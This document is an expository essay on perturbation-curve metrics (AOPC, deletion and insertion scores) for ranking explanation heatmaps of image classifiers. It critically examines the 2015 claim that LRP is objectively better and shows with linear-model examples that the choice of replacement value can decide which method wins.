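# Using perturbation curves to claim that one explanation method is objectively better than another

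## What a perturbation curve measures

A perturbation curve plots a machine-learning model's score against the share of the input that an experimenter has removed. The experimenter removes parts of the input in the order given by a heatmap, which assigns each part (a pixel, an image region, a word) a number for how much it mattered to one output of the model. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies why trained models produce their outputs, use these curves to compare explanation methods, the procedures that generate heatmaps. They count the method whose heatmaps make the score fall fastest as the best. Since 2015 researchers have offered the result as an objective measure of quality, and that description depends on several steps of reasoning from the curve to the conclusion that one method is better.

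### Heatmaps and the missing answer key

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class it covers, such as 0.93 for "goldfish", but gives no reason for the score. An explanation method takes the photograph, the class and the classifier (the *evaluated model*) and returns a heatmap, which people usually view as a colour overlay with the most important areas in red. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues write the evaluated model as a function $f$, its score for an image $x$ as $f(x)$, and the heatmap as a value $h_p$ for every pixel $p$.

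Their example is a handwritten 3. A map that highlights the whole digit shows where it is, but not why it is a 3 rather than an 8 or a 9. A more informative map marks the horizontal bar and the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. Empty space and background can be evidence, so a good heatmap need not trace the object's outline.

Heatmaps are hard to grade. In one test, called the pointing game, people draw a box around each object, and researchers count how often the heatmap's hottest pixel falls inside it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) report such a test but object to relying on it. A model may detect cars partly by the road, and a heatmap that correctly marks the road then loses points because the road is outside the box. The box records where a person sees the car, whereas the heatmap is meant to show what the model's output depended on. Researchers use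 *faithfulness* for how correctly a heatmap shows that dependence, and *plausibility* for how well it agrees with human annotation.

Knowing the model completely does not determine a single correct attribution either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), shows this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. With a starting point of $(0, 0)$, one standard method gives each input half the credit for the output. With a starting point of $(1, 0)$, the same method gives all the credit to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ has changed. Both answers are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different starting point.

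One exception is a protocol from Bastings and colleagues, described in the survey. They inject a known verbal shortcut into a text classifier's training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and then check whether explanation methods rank the shortcut words near the top. For an ordinary photograph and an ordinary network, nobody has a known answer to check against, and the methods disagree considerably. Krishna and colleagues, also according to Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

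### Eight explanation methods

The methods that recur in these comparisons differ in how they arrive at their numbers.

- *Gradient*, or sensitivity analysis, takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. It measures how much a tiny change to that pixel would move the score.
- *Gradient times input* multiplies that derivative by the pixel's own value, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$.
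- *Integrated gradients* starts from a reference input such as a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real image, and multiplies by the difference between the two. The resulting values add up to the difference between the two scores.
- *Deconvolution* sends the output signal backwards through the network's filters to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way.
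- *LRP* (layer-wise relevance propagation) splits the output score among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. The total stays constant from layer to layer, and pixels can receive negative values as evidence against the class.
- *Grad-CAM* works on the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse feature maps. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps together, drops negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image.
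- *RISE* covers the image with many random masks, records the score for each masked version, and averages the masks with those scores as weights. It needs no access to the inside of the network.
- *SHAP* borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory: a feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which features could join the input. The exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so in practice programs usually approximate it.

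Heatmaps from different explanation methods do not share a unit. LRP values divide up a score, while the gradient maps that Samek and colleagues computed are unsigned because they take the size of the derivative across the colour channels. But each heatmap ranks the parts of the image, and the perturbation curve uses that ranking.

### Removing the input in order

The procedure is short.

1. Compute a heatmap for the class that the model predicts, and sort the regions of the image by heatmap value, highest first.
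2. Replace the top region with something meant to be uninformative: black, the average colour of the dataset, noise, blur. This choice is the *replacement rule*.
3. Run the altered image through the same, unchanged model and record the score for the original class.
4. Replace the next region too, keep the earlier replacements in place, and record the score again. Continue for $L$ steps.
5. Do the same for every test image and every explanation method, and average the results over the images.

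Samek and colleagues call this removal order *most relevant first*. They summarise the curve with a single number, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Each term is the total drop in score after $k$ replacements. The term for $k=0$ is always zero, but it is still counted in the divisor. A ranking that puts the most important regions first produces large drops early, and these persist through the later terms, so a higher AOPC counts as better.

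Suppose an image consists of four regions, A, B, C and D, which contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to a score of 1.0. Suppose also that removing a region subtracts its contribution and changes nothing else.

| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (correct) | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.60 |
| B, A, C, D | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.58 |
| A, B, D, C | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.58 |
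| D, C, B, A | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0.40 |

For the correct order, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.60. Swapping A and B raises one of the five scores by 0.1, which lowers the average drop by 0.02.

Swapping C and D lowers AOPC by exactly as much, so over a complete removal, a mistake at the bottom of the list counts as heavily as an equal mistake at the top. This changes if the experimenter stops early. After two removals, the orders A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C have the same curve and the same AOPC, about 0.37. Samek and colleagues accept this because they are interested in the highly relevant regions, not in how a heatmap sorts the rest.

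The possible values also span a narrow range. In the toy case, all 24 orders score between 0.40 and 0.60, with an average of 0.50. An AOPC of 0.58 therefore means little without the AOPC of a random order on the same images, so careful comparisons include one.

Step size matters for a similar reason. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) points out that in very large images, such as microscope slides, the evidence can occupy less than 0.01% of the area. With evenly spaced steps, the first removal takes all of it, so the curve cannot show whether the heatmap ranked it first. The remedy there is to space the steps logarithmically, with tiny removals at the start.

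### Deletion, insertion and the reverse order

The scores most common in current work come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko. Their *deletion score* is the area under the most-relevant-first curve, with the removed share of the image on the horizontal axis, and lower counts as better. The pseudocode in the supplementary material for *RISE* sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step until all are zero, then computes the area. AOPC averages the drop in the model's score and the deletion score averages what remains, so over the same steps the two carry nearly the same information. In the toy case, with straight lines between the points, the deletion score is 0.375 for the correct order and 0.40 for B, A, C, D.

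The *insertion score* reverses the deletion procedure. The experimenter starts with an emptied image, restores the top-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the rising curve. A higher score counts as better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the image because a blank canvas can create misleading evidence. For example, an oval patch on a plain background may pass for a balloon. For deletion they use a constant value instead, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The choice of replacement affects the scores, and they note that starting from a blurred image raised the insertion scores of all methods.

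One can also remove the regions in order of relevance, *least relevant first*. A good heatmap should then keep the score high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve counts as better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses this order, replacing pixels with the mean colour at 128 evenly spaced levels up to 90% of the image. Some studies add a random removal order for comparison.

With the same replacement rule, insertion and least-relevant-first removal pass through the same images in opposite directions. Restoring the top two of four regions, A and B, leaves the filling in C and D. Removing C and D from the full image produces the same picture. The general case follows from the notation in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which treats the insertion score as an average of the model's score over partly restored images,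 each defined by the set of pixels that come from the original. Both procedures use the same sets, so the areas under their curves are equal.

In the toy case, insertion gives 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and least-relevant-first removal gives the same values in reverse, so the area under each curve is 0.625. The curves are sure to match this way only if insertion and removal use the same replacement values. The protocol in *FRInGe* (2026) meets this condition because insertion starts from the same blurred copy of the image that deletion uses as filling. In the original *RISE* set-up, insertion starts from a blurred image, so it matches least-relevant-first removal that fills with blur, but not removal that fills with zeros.

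In the toy example, the deletion score of 0.375 and the insertion score of 0.625 add up to exactly 1 because contributions are assumed to add. Whichever heatmap wins on one score must therefore win on the other. Real networks generally lack this property. When regions interact, the two curves can provide different information, and sometimes a curve provides very little. For the product $x_1 x_2$, setting either input to zero takes the score to zero, so the most-relevant-first curve is 1, 0, 0 for both possible rankings.

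Many researchers now combine both scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and uses the difference as its measure of faithfulness.

### What the ranking leaves out

All of these scores depend only on the order of the heatmap's values. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère demonstrated this with a heatmap for a bird photograph in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022). They multiplied all its values by a coefficient and applied a softmax, a function that exaggerates differences but preserves order. With larger coefficients, a diffuse glow over the bird shrank to a small bright spot. A person would interpret the four maps in the paper quite differently, but their deletion and insertion scores were identical.

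In the toy case, a heatmap with the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 reports the contributions exactly. A heatmap with 0.97, 0.01, 0.009 and 0.008 falsely attributes nearly all of the score to region A. Both earn an AOPC of 0.60 because they rank the regions in the same order. To take the size of the values into account, Gomez and colleagues proposed extra measures, including the correlation between each region's heatmap value and the change in score when that region is removed. Some other tests do depend on size. For example, the sum of the positive heatmap values inside an annotated box depends on how a method scales its map and where it puts zero.

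The removal order also involves a choice, because an explanation of a colour image gives each pixel three values, which can be negative. The protocol in *FRInGe* ranks pixels by the largest absolute value among the three channels, so strong evidence against the class goes to the top of the list along with strong evidence for it. Samek and colleagues, using LRP, sum the channels and keep the sign, which puts evidence against the class at the bottom. The two conventions can produce different removal orders, and therefore different curves, from the same raw values.

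### From a faster drop to "objectively better"

Samek and colleagues introduced AOPC because people could judge heatmaps by eye but, in their account, lacked an objective measure of quality. They then used AOPC to conclude that LRP explains a network's decisions better than gradients or deconvolution do. Petsiuk and colleagues called their scores "objective (free from human bias)". Both groups can defensibly call their measures objective in the sense that no person decides which parts of the image ought to matter. The procedure is automatic, and anyone can repeat it with the same settings.

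The inference is still in use, often with "faithful" in the place of "objectively better". Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, present a method for video classifiers and measure it by the insertion area minus the most-relevant-first area, with the dataset mean as filling. When they rank whole frames, READ reaches 0.298 on the instructional-video dataset COIN, against 0.253 for a version of LRP built for the same kind of network. On Kinetics-400, a set of human-action clips, the figures are 0.144 and 0.139. They conclude that READ has the strongest temporal faithfulness on those two datasets. (On a third dataset the LRP version leads, 0.184 to 0.154.)

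They also ran two controls that use no information from the model, a random order and one that favours the centre. For regions within frames on the third dataset, Something-Something V2, the centre control scored 0.101 and the random one −0.031. Part of a good score can therefore come from assuming that the action is in the middle of the picture.

To get from such numbers to the statement that one method explains the model better than another, one needs four assumptions.

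1. **Replacing a region removes its information and adds none.** The fall in score is then due to the loss of what was there, and not to the filling or to the edge around it. In the toy case this is true by stipulation.

2. **The model's response to the altered input shows what it used in the original.** A half-blackened photograph is usually an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike the images in the model's training data. The inference takes scores on such pictures as evidence about how the model arrived at its score for the intact one.

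3. **The speed of the decline tests what the heatmap claims.** A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, an LRP map divides up a score, and SHAP averages over many combinations of present and absent features. The curve holds all of them to one standard, which is how early the score falls when whole regions disappear one after another.

4. **The method ranking holds across images and settings.** An experiment yields an average over one set of images, for one evaluated model, with one replacement rule, one region size and one removal order. "Better", without further qualification, extends the resulting order of methods to images and settings outside the experiment.

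## The 2015 comparison that introduced the claim

AOPC grew out of a test on handwritten digits. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and checked its heatmaps by *pixel flipping*. They used a network with 99.2% accuracy, whose input pixels ranged from −1 (white) to 1 (black). They flipped pixels in the order given by the heatmap, multiplying each value by −1, and recorded how the score for the correct digit changed.

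The score fell fast when they flipped pixels with the highest LRP values first, and far more slowly when they started with values near zero. It also fell fast when they flipped only pixels with high LRP values outside the strokes, and a 3 became an 8. Because these blank pixels mattered too, they declined to grade heatmaps against the outline of the digit.

Flipping a pixel removes evidence and puts the opposite evidence in its place. When ink fills the gap on the left of a 3, the score for "3" drops partly because the picture now shows an 8. Bach and colleagues had also trained the network on images with 10% salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), so a digit with a few flipped pixels resembled the training data, an advantage that photographs lack.

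The researchers called their test semi-quantitative and a starting point. They admitted that using digits gave their method a mild advantage, since people and networks probably rely on similar features to recognize them. They also expected problems with photographs, because a grey box may hide a flower but will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

### From flipped pixels to noisy squares

Samek and colleagues, all five of whom had worked on LRP, extended the test to colour photographs later in 2015. They replaced the flip with a general function $g$ that destroys the information at one location:

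$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the location the heatmap ranks $k$th. On the digits, $g$ flips one pixel. In the new experiment, $g$ gives each pixel in a 9 × 9 square a random colour value, with all values equally likely.

Bach and colleagues had written that it was unclear how to evaluate a heatmap other than by looking at it. Samek and colleagues offered the extended procedure as an answer. They called it objective because it grades heatmaps using the classifier's output, without a model of how people judge them.

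They compared LRP, sensitivity analysis and deconvolution with a random order of removal, using 5,040 images from each of three datasets. ILSVRC2012 consists mostly of photographs of objects, while MIT Places and SUN397 contain scenes, such as abbeys and volcanoes. They used two networks with the same architecture, both trained by other researchers, and did not modify them. The Caffe reference model was used for ILSVRC2012, and a scene classifier for both MIT Places and SUN397.

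In each image they replaced the 100 top-ranked squares one after another. Each square covers 0.157% of the image, so by the end they had replaced 15.7% of it. They repeated the random filling ten times to reduce the effect of chance. The heatmaps explain whichever class the network predicts, so the procedure needs no correct labels.

LRP is a family of rules, and the team entered three versions. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ the relevance that neuron $j$ has already received. The $\epsilon$ rule passes relevance down as follows:

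$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)}\, R_j$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero when positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and −1. With $\epsilon = 0$, the two inputs get relevance 3 and −1, which add up to 2. With $\epsilon = 100$, they get about 0.06 and −0.02, so nearly all the relevance is lost. A neuron with a total input in the thousands would lose little, so a large $\epsilon$ mainly reduces the relevance passed back through neurons with a small total input.

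The team tried $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 100$. Their other version, the $\alpha\beta$ rule, distributes positive and negative contributions separately, with weights of 2 and −1. In the example it assigns 4 and −2 to the inputs, so it preserves the total exactly. They took all these settings from the original LRP work without tuning them.

### LRP comes first on all three sets

LRP had the largest AOPC on every image set, followed by deconvolution. LRP's lead over random removal was much greater on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene sets. Samek and colleagues' explanation is that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so even random removal soon hits some of it, whereas the background of an object photograph matters less.

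Samek and colleagues say LRP beat deconvolution because it distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it and normalises its scores from layer to layer. The results within the LRP family fit the second reason badly, because the most successful version was the one that departs furthest from preserving the total score between layers. The $\epsilon$ rule did slightly better than the $\alpha\beta$ rule, and they add in the 2017 journal version that $\epsilon = 100$ did much better than $\epsilon = 0.01$.

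They also compared the heatmaps by complexity. They considered a good heatmap to be sparse and free of noise, and because noisy images compress badly, they used file size as a measure. On ILSVRC2012 the PNG files averaged 177 kB for sensitivity, 164 kB for deconvolution and 154 kB for LRP. The JPEG files averaged 22, 18 and 13 kB. The order was the same on the other two datasets and with a standard measure of image entropy.

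This agreement adds little support for the claim about explanations. File size depends only on the heatmap, and one can compute it without running the network. A map with a single dot in an arbitrary corner would compress better than any of these heatmaps. The preference for sparse maps is also a human one, and the team had set out to keep human preferences out of the grading.

In a separate experiment, Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that the AOPC of its heatmaps correlated with its performance during training. They suggest that AOPC could help to judge a network without labelled test data, at least among networks of the same design, but they present this only as a first indication.

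The correlation also makes it harder to use AOPC to grade explanation methods. A low value can come from a bad heatmap, or from a good heatmap of a network that has not learned much. Samek and colleagues acknowledge this when they point out that a random classifier produces random heatmaps. Their main comparison avoids the problem by using the same network for every method on a given image set. But an AOPC value taken out of that comparison reflects both the network and the method, and the methods may rank differently on other networks.

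### Why random noise?

Samek and colleagues defend the use of uniform noise by defining a region as highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Uniform noise comes close to arbitrary replacement, whereas a more specialised filling would test only whether that particular filling lowers the score. In the 2017 version, they add that a statistical model of plausible image patches would add assumptions to the test, while uniform noise treats all regions equally.

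An appendix to the 2015 version compares four replacement rules on SUN397:

- noise with all colours equally likely;
- noise from a distribution that matches the colour statistics of real images;
- the average colour at each position over all images;
- a blur.

For each rule, the team removed squares from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. A large area means that applying the rule to important squares removes much more of the evidence for the class than applying it to unimportant ones. Both kinds of noise produced much larger areas than the average colour or the blur. With blurred squares, the most-relevant-first curve stayed fairly flat, which means the network could still classify the picture.

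All the heatmaps in this appendix came from LRP. Samek and colleagues note that the gap reflects the heatmap, the network and the replacement rule together. A large gap therefore shows that LRP's ranking works well with random-noise replacement on this network. It doesn't show whether sensitivity or deconvolution would have done relatively better with another replacement rule. They might have, because even for a simple linear model the choice of replacement value can decide which method scores better.

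The two versions also differ on what a good replacement rule should do. In the 2015 appendix, an ideal rule removes information without adding structure and keeps the altered image near the *data manifold*, the small part of the space of all possible images that contains the realistic ones. In the 2017 version, Samek and colleagues say uniform noise has the advantage of testing the classifier *off* the manifold. Results on such images may be of interest, but they describe how the network behaves under noise, and a further argument is needed to connect them to what the network did with the clean photograph.

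### Did the test favour LRP?

The team had invented LRP, one of the methods compared, so they address the suspicion that their test favors it. They argue that it doesn't, because the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by relevance to the classification, while LRP is based on a different principle, the preservation of total relevance. They even see a slight disadvantage for LRP, which assumes that a score of zero means maximal uncertainty. That assumption suits a yes-or-no classifier, but these networks choose among many classes and are probably most uncertain at some positive score. The team could have retrained the networks to suit LRP, but preferred to use other people's models as they were.

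The argument about preservation is sound, and the success of $\epsilon = 100$ strengthens it, since a version of LRP that loses much of the total still wins. But a test can favor a method in other ways. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), by the same five researchers, describes deterioration guided by the heatmap as a test that "follows the semantic behind LRP". LRP's high positive values, unlike those of sensitivity analysis, are meant to mark whatever supports the positive decision, so removing those parts should lower the score.

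Samek and colleagues themselves write that a gradient shows what change would make the image more or less like a car, not which parts of the image are evidence for a car. In the 2017 version, they illustrate this with a photograph of a scooter on an empty street. A sensitivity map can correctly mark the street, because drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score. But the street is only weak evidence for the scooter already in the picture.

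The difference is exact in a linear model, where the score $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p$ is a weighted sum of pixel values. As *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains, sensitivity analysis gives pixel $p$ the value $|w_p|$ or $w_p^2$ and ignores the pixel's own value. A decomposition such as LRP uses both the weight and the pixel value. Suppose one pixel has weight 5 and value 0.1, and another has weight 2 and value 1. The two methods rank these pixels in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Using $|w_p|$, sensitivity analysis ranks the first pixel higher, 5 to 2. The decomposition ranks the second pixel higher because it contributes 2 to the score, while the first contributes only 0.5.

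Samek and colleagues therefore judge sensitivity by a standard that, by their own account, it isn't meant to meet. They call its maps suboptimal explanations of the decision, which is acceptable if "explanation" means an account of what supports the score in this image. The third assumption behind the inference, that the speed of the decline tests what the heatmap is meant to show, then fails for sensitivity, the method that LRP beats most clearly.

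To check whether the result was stable, the team repeated the evaluation with *dropout* switched on. Dropout disables a random part of the network's units, and engineers normally use it only during training. The results were qualitatively the same, so the outcome does not depend on one exact setting of the network, although the versions with dropout still share its weights and architecture.

### Sensitivity below chance on SUN397

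The sensitivity curve lay below the random-removal curve on SUN397 but clearly above it on MIT Places, at least over the first steps, even though the network, method and replacement rule were the same. A ranking that performs below chance is worse than uninformative, because removing the squares it puts first affects the network's output less than removing average squares.

Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The scene classifier was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 photographs lie off its data manifold. A gradient there describes the local slope of $f$ in a region where, in their words, $f$ "has not been trained properly". They argue that LRP and deconvolution are less affected because these methods give global explanations and do not depend on the slope at one point.

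If they are right, the explanation weakens the second assumption, that the model's response to an altered input shows what it used in the original. SUN397 contains ordinary photographs, and the team kept only images from categories that the classifier covers. A photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise differs far more from anything in MIT Places. Every score in AOPC, except the one for the intact image, comes from a picture with added noise. If the network is unreliable around an unfamiliar photograph of an abbey, there is less reason to trust its score for the same photograph with noise over nearly a sixth of it.

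One can reasonably reply that gradients are more fragile than scores. A function can have an erratic gradient at a point and still give sensible values all around it, which would make the gradient maps worse without affecting AOPC. But this reply needs evidence that scores on noisy pictures reflect what the network used in the clean ones, and the 2015 comparison did not test that.

There is also some reason to doubt the explanation itself, which supposes that the SUN photographs lie outside the network's competence. In *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014), who built MIT Places and trained the scene classifier, tested it on photographs from the same 205 categories in both collections. It classified 66.2% of the SUN photographs correctly, against 50.0% of the test photographs from Places.

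That does not refute Samek and colleagues, since a network can classify a picture correctly and still have a noisy gradient there. The SUN photographs may also be easier to classify. Zhou and colleagues showed people random pairs of pictures from SUN, Places and ImageNet and asked which pair was most similar. People chose a SUN pair in 50% of trials and a Places pair in 17%, so the SUN pictures vary less. But Samek and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar the images are to the network. They inferred it from the collection the images come from, so the cause of the below-chance result is still unknown. With everything else fixed, changing the photographs moved sensitivity from one side of chance to the other, which is a reason to doubt the fourth assumption, that a ranking of methods carries over to new images.

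### A better ordering and a better explanation

The curves show that replacing squares chosen by LRP with noise lowers the score of these two networks faster, on average, than replacing squares chosen by gradients, deconvolution or chance. LRP's first place is fairly robust. In an appendix to the 2017 version, Samek and colleagues repeat the comparison with regions of 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 19 × 19 pixels, and a version of LRP's $\epsilon$ rule comes first each time. The best setting there was $\epsilon = 1$, which they had not tried in 2015.

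The order of the other two methods is less stable because it depends on region size, which Samek and colleagues chose partly to save computing time. Deconvolution looks more faithful than sensitivity only with squares of 9 × 9 or 19 × 19 pixels. The team connects this with the filters in the networks, which are up to 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution heatmaps tend to look like pictures of these filters. A large square of noise wipes out a filter's whole pattern, while a single changed pixel barely affects its response. Region size also changes how much of the image is replaced. A hundred single pixels make up about 0.2% of the picture, and a hundred of the largest squares about 70%.

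Samek and colleagues conclude from such results that LRP better explains why a network made a particular decision. But AOPC is an average over thousands of decisions, so LRP can have the higher AOPC and still give the worse ranking on many individual images. They also credit LRP as a whole, although the comparison cannot show which of its features raised the AOPC. LRP differs from the sensitivity maps in at least three ways: it has its own propagation rules, it takes the pixel values into account, and it keeps the sign. Without the sign, a region that lowers the network's score can rank near the top, and replacing it may raise the score.

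Gradient times input would have been the natural control, because it uses pixel values and signs without a special propagation rule. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the $\epsilon$ rule gives exactly the gradient times the input as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, if the network consists of piecewise linear units and the calculation includes the bias terms. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the $\epsilon$ rule amounts to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its input replaces the slope of its activation function. This modified gradient equals the ordinary one for rectified linear units, which pass positive values on unchanged and block negative ones, because the ratio and the slope are both 1 when a unit is active and 0 when it is not.

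The equivalence is only approximate for the 2015 networks, because they contain normalisation layers that are not piecewise linear, and it does not cover $\epsilon = 100$ or the $\alpha\beta$ rule. But the version with $\epsilon = 0.01$ must have been close to gradient times input, and it did much worse than $\epsilon = 100$, which suggests that the propagation rule affects the order of removal. The comparison does not determine how much of LRP's lead over sensitivity comes from the rule and how much from pixel values and signs.

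## How the replacement value selects the winner

The 2015 comparison left open whether another replacement rule would have put another method first. A calculation for a linear model shows that the winner depends on the replacement value, even when the model is completely known and every heatmap is correct by its own definition.

### The best removal order for a linear model

Take a model with the score $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and suppose the replacement rule puts the value $r_i$ in place of feature $x_i$. The score then drops by

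$$\delta_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i).$$

The drop is the same whichever other features the experimenter has already replaced, because the terms of a sum do not interact. If the experimenter removes $d$ features in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the scores after each removal add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{(k)}) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\,\delta_{u_j}.$$

The first drop counts $d$ times because it lowers every score that follows, and the last drop counts once. The deletion score is lowest when the subtracted sum is largest. By the *rearrangement inequality*, a sum of products of two lists is largest when the largest number in one list is paired with the largest in the other, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The best order is therefore from the highest $\delta_i$ to the lowest.

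To see why, suppose an order removes feature $a$ just before feature $b$, although $\delta_a < \delta_b$. Swapping them changes only one point on the curve, the score between the two removals, which falls by $\delta_b - \delta_a$. Every order that isn't sorted contains a neighbouring pair like this, so a swap can improve it. The sorted order also gives the best insertion score if insertion uses the same replacement values.

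### Three replacement rules for one input

Let the weights be $w = (3, 1, 2)$ and the input $x = (0.2, 2.0, 0.5)$, with $b = 0$. The score is $0.6 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.6$. The plain gradient equals the weights, so it ranks the features in the order 1, 3, 2. Gradient times input gives 0.6, 2.0 and 1.0, so it ranks them in the reverse order, 2, 3, 1.

The table shows the results of three replacement rules. The last two columns give the average score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals, where a lower average is better.

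| Replacement | Drops for features 1, 2, 3 | Best order | Plain gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.6, 2.0, 1.0 | 2, 3, 1 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| Own value minus 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 1, 3, 2 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| Dataset means (−1.0, 1.5, 0.5) | 3.6, 0.5, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.78 | 2.33 |

When features are replaced with zeros, gradient times input has the best possible order and the plain gradient has the worst. Subtracting 0.1 from each feature instead reverses this. When features are replaced with their dataset means, the order 1, 2, 3 beats both methods, with an average of 0.65. Feature 3 contributes 1.0 to the score, but it equals its mean, so replacing it changes nothing. Feature 1 contributes 0.6 but is far from its mean, so replacing it has a larger effect.

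All three rows use the same model, input and pair of heatmaps. A researcher who ran only the first test would report that gradient times input explains the model better, and one who ran only the second would report the opposite.

For any replacement rule, some method is sure to win. In a linear model the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, so integrated gradients with the replacement value $r$ as its reference returns $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the quantity that determines the best deletion order. The choice of replacement value therefore determines which explanation wins. The deletion score measures how well a method's ranking agrees with a comparison between $x$ and $r$, so a method that compares $x$ with something else can lose without being wrong.

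The plain gradient is sure to win if $x_i - r_i$ is the same positive number for every feature, as in the second row. Filling parts of a photograph with black, an average colour or any other fixed colour does not make this difference the same for every feature, so the plain gradient starts such a test at a disadvantage.

### Random noise and averages over several rules

The formula also covers the uniform noise used in the 2015 comparison, although Samek and colleagues did not analyse it this way. If each $r_i$ is drawn uniformly from a range with midpoint $m$, the expected drop is $w_i(x_i - m)$, so uniform noise has the same average effect on a linear model as a flat mid-grey filling.

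Image networks often work with colours measured relative to the dataset average. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues subtract 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from red, green and blue values that run from 0 to 1. An input of zero then stands for a colour close to mid-grey, so replacing pixels with uniform noise favours nearly the same order as replacing them with zero, which favours the order given by gradient times input. If the 2015 networks received their input in a similar form, the test favoured methods that take pixel values into account over sensitivity analysis.

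This is an inference from a linear model, and the 2015 results show its limits. The formula predicts similar curves for noise and the average colour, but in the 2015 appendix noise separated the two removal orders far more than the average colour did. In a deep network, noise must have effects beyond shifting each pixel's average value, such as adding edges and texture. The lean towards pixel values plausibly explains part of LRP's advantage over sensitivity, but nobody has measured how much.

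Some researchers average scores over several replacement rules to avoid choosing one. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which presents a new explanation method, reports ImageNet scores averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred replacement. An average is less sensitive to one unlucky replacement value, but adding or leaving out one rule can still change the winner. In a linear model, averaging deletion scores over several rules gives the same result as a single rule that uses the average of their replacement values. For the three rules in the table, the average drops are 1.5, 0.87 and 0.4, so the best order is 1, 2, 3. The dataset means determine this order because they produce by far the largest single drop.

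### Two propositions and a sign error

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves results of this kind for six explanation methods on a linear model. The six include *occlusion*, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in score, and *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

Their Proposition 3.1 concerns zero replacement. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best deletion score, because each of them ranks the features by $w_i x_i$. This is easy to see for occlusion, which measures that product directly. For RISE, with each feature visible in half of the masks, the value for feature $i$ is

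$$b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + w_i x_i\Big).$$

Only the last term varies from feature to feature, so the features are again ranked by $w_i x_i$. The proof drops a minus sign and so minimises the removed contributions where it should maximise them, but its conclusion is correct.

In Proposition 3.2, the experimenter perturbs a feature by adding noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient (which they call saliency) and SmoothGrad are optimal in this case because both return $w_i$. As printed, this is wrong, because the noise has a mean of one half. The expected new value is $x_i + 0.5$ and the expected drop in the score is $-w_i/2$, so the score rises when the weight is positive. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from perturbing the features with the smallest weights first, whereas ranking by the gradient puts the largest weights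 first.

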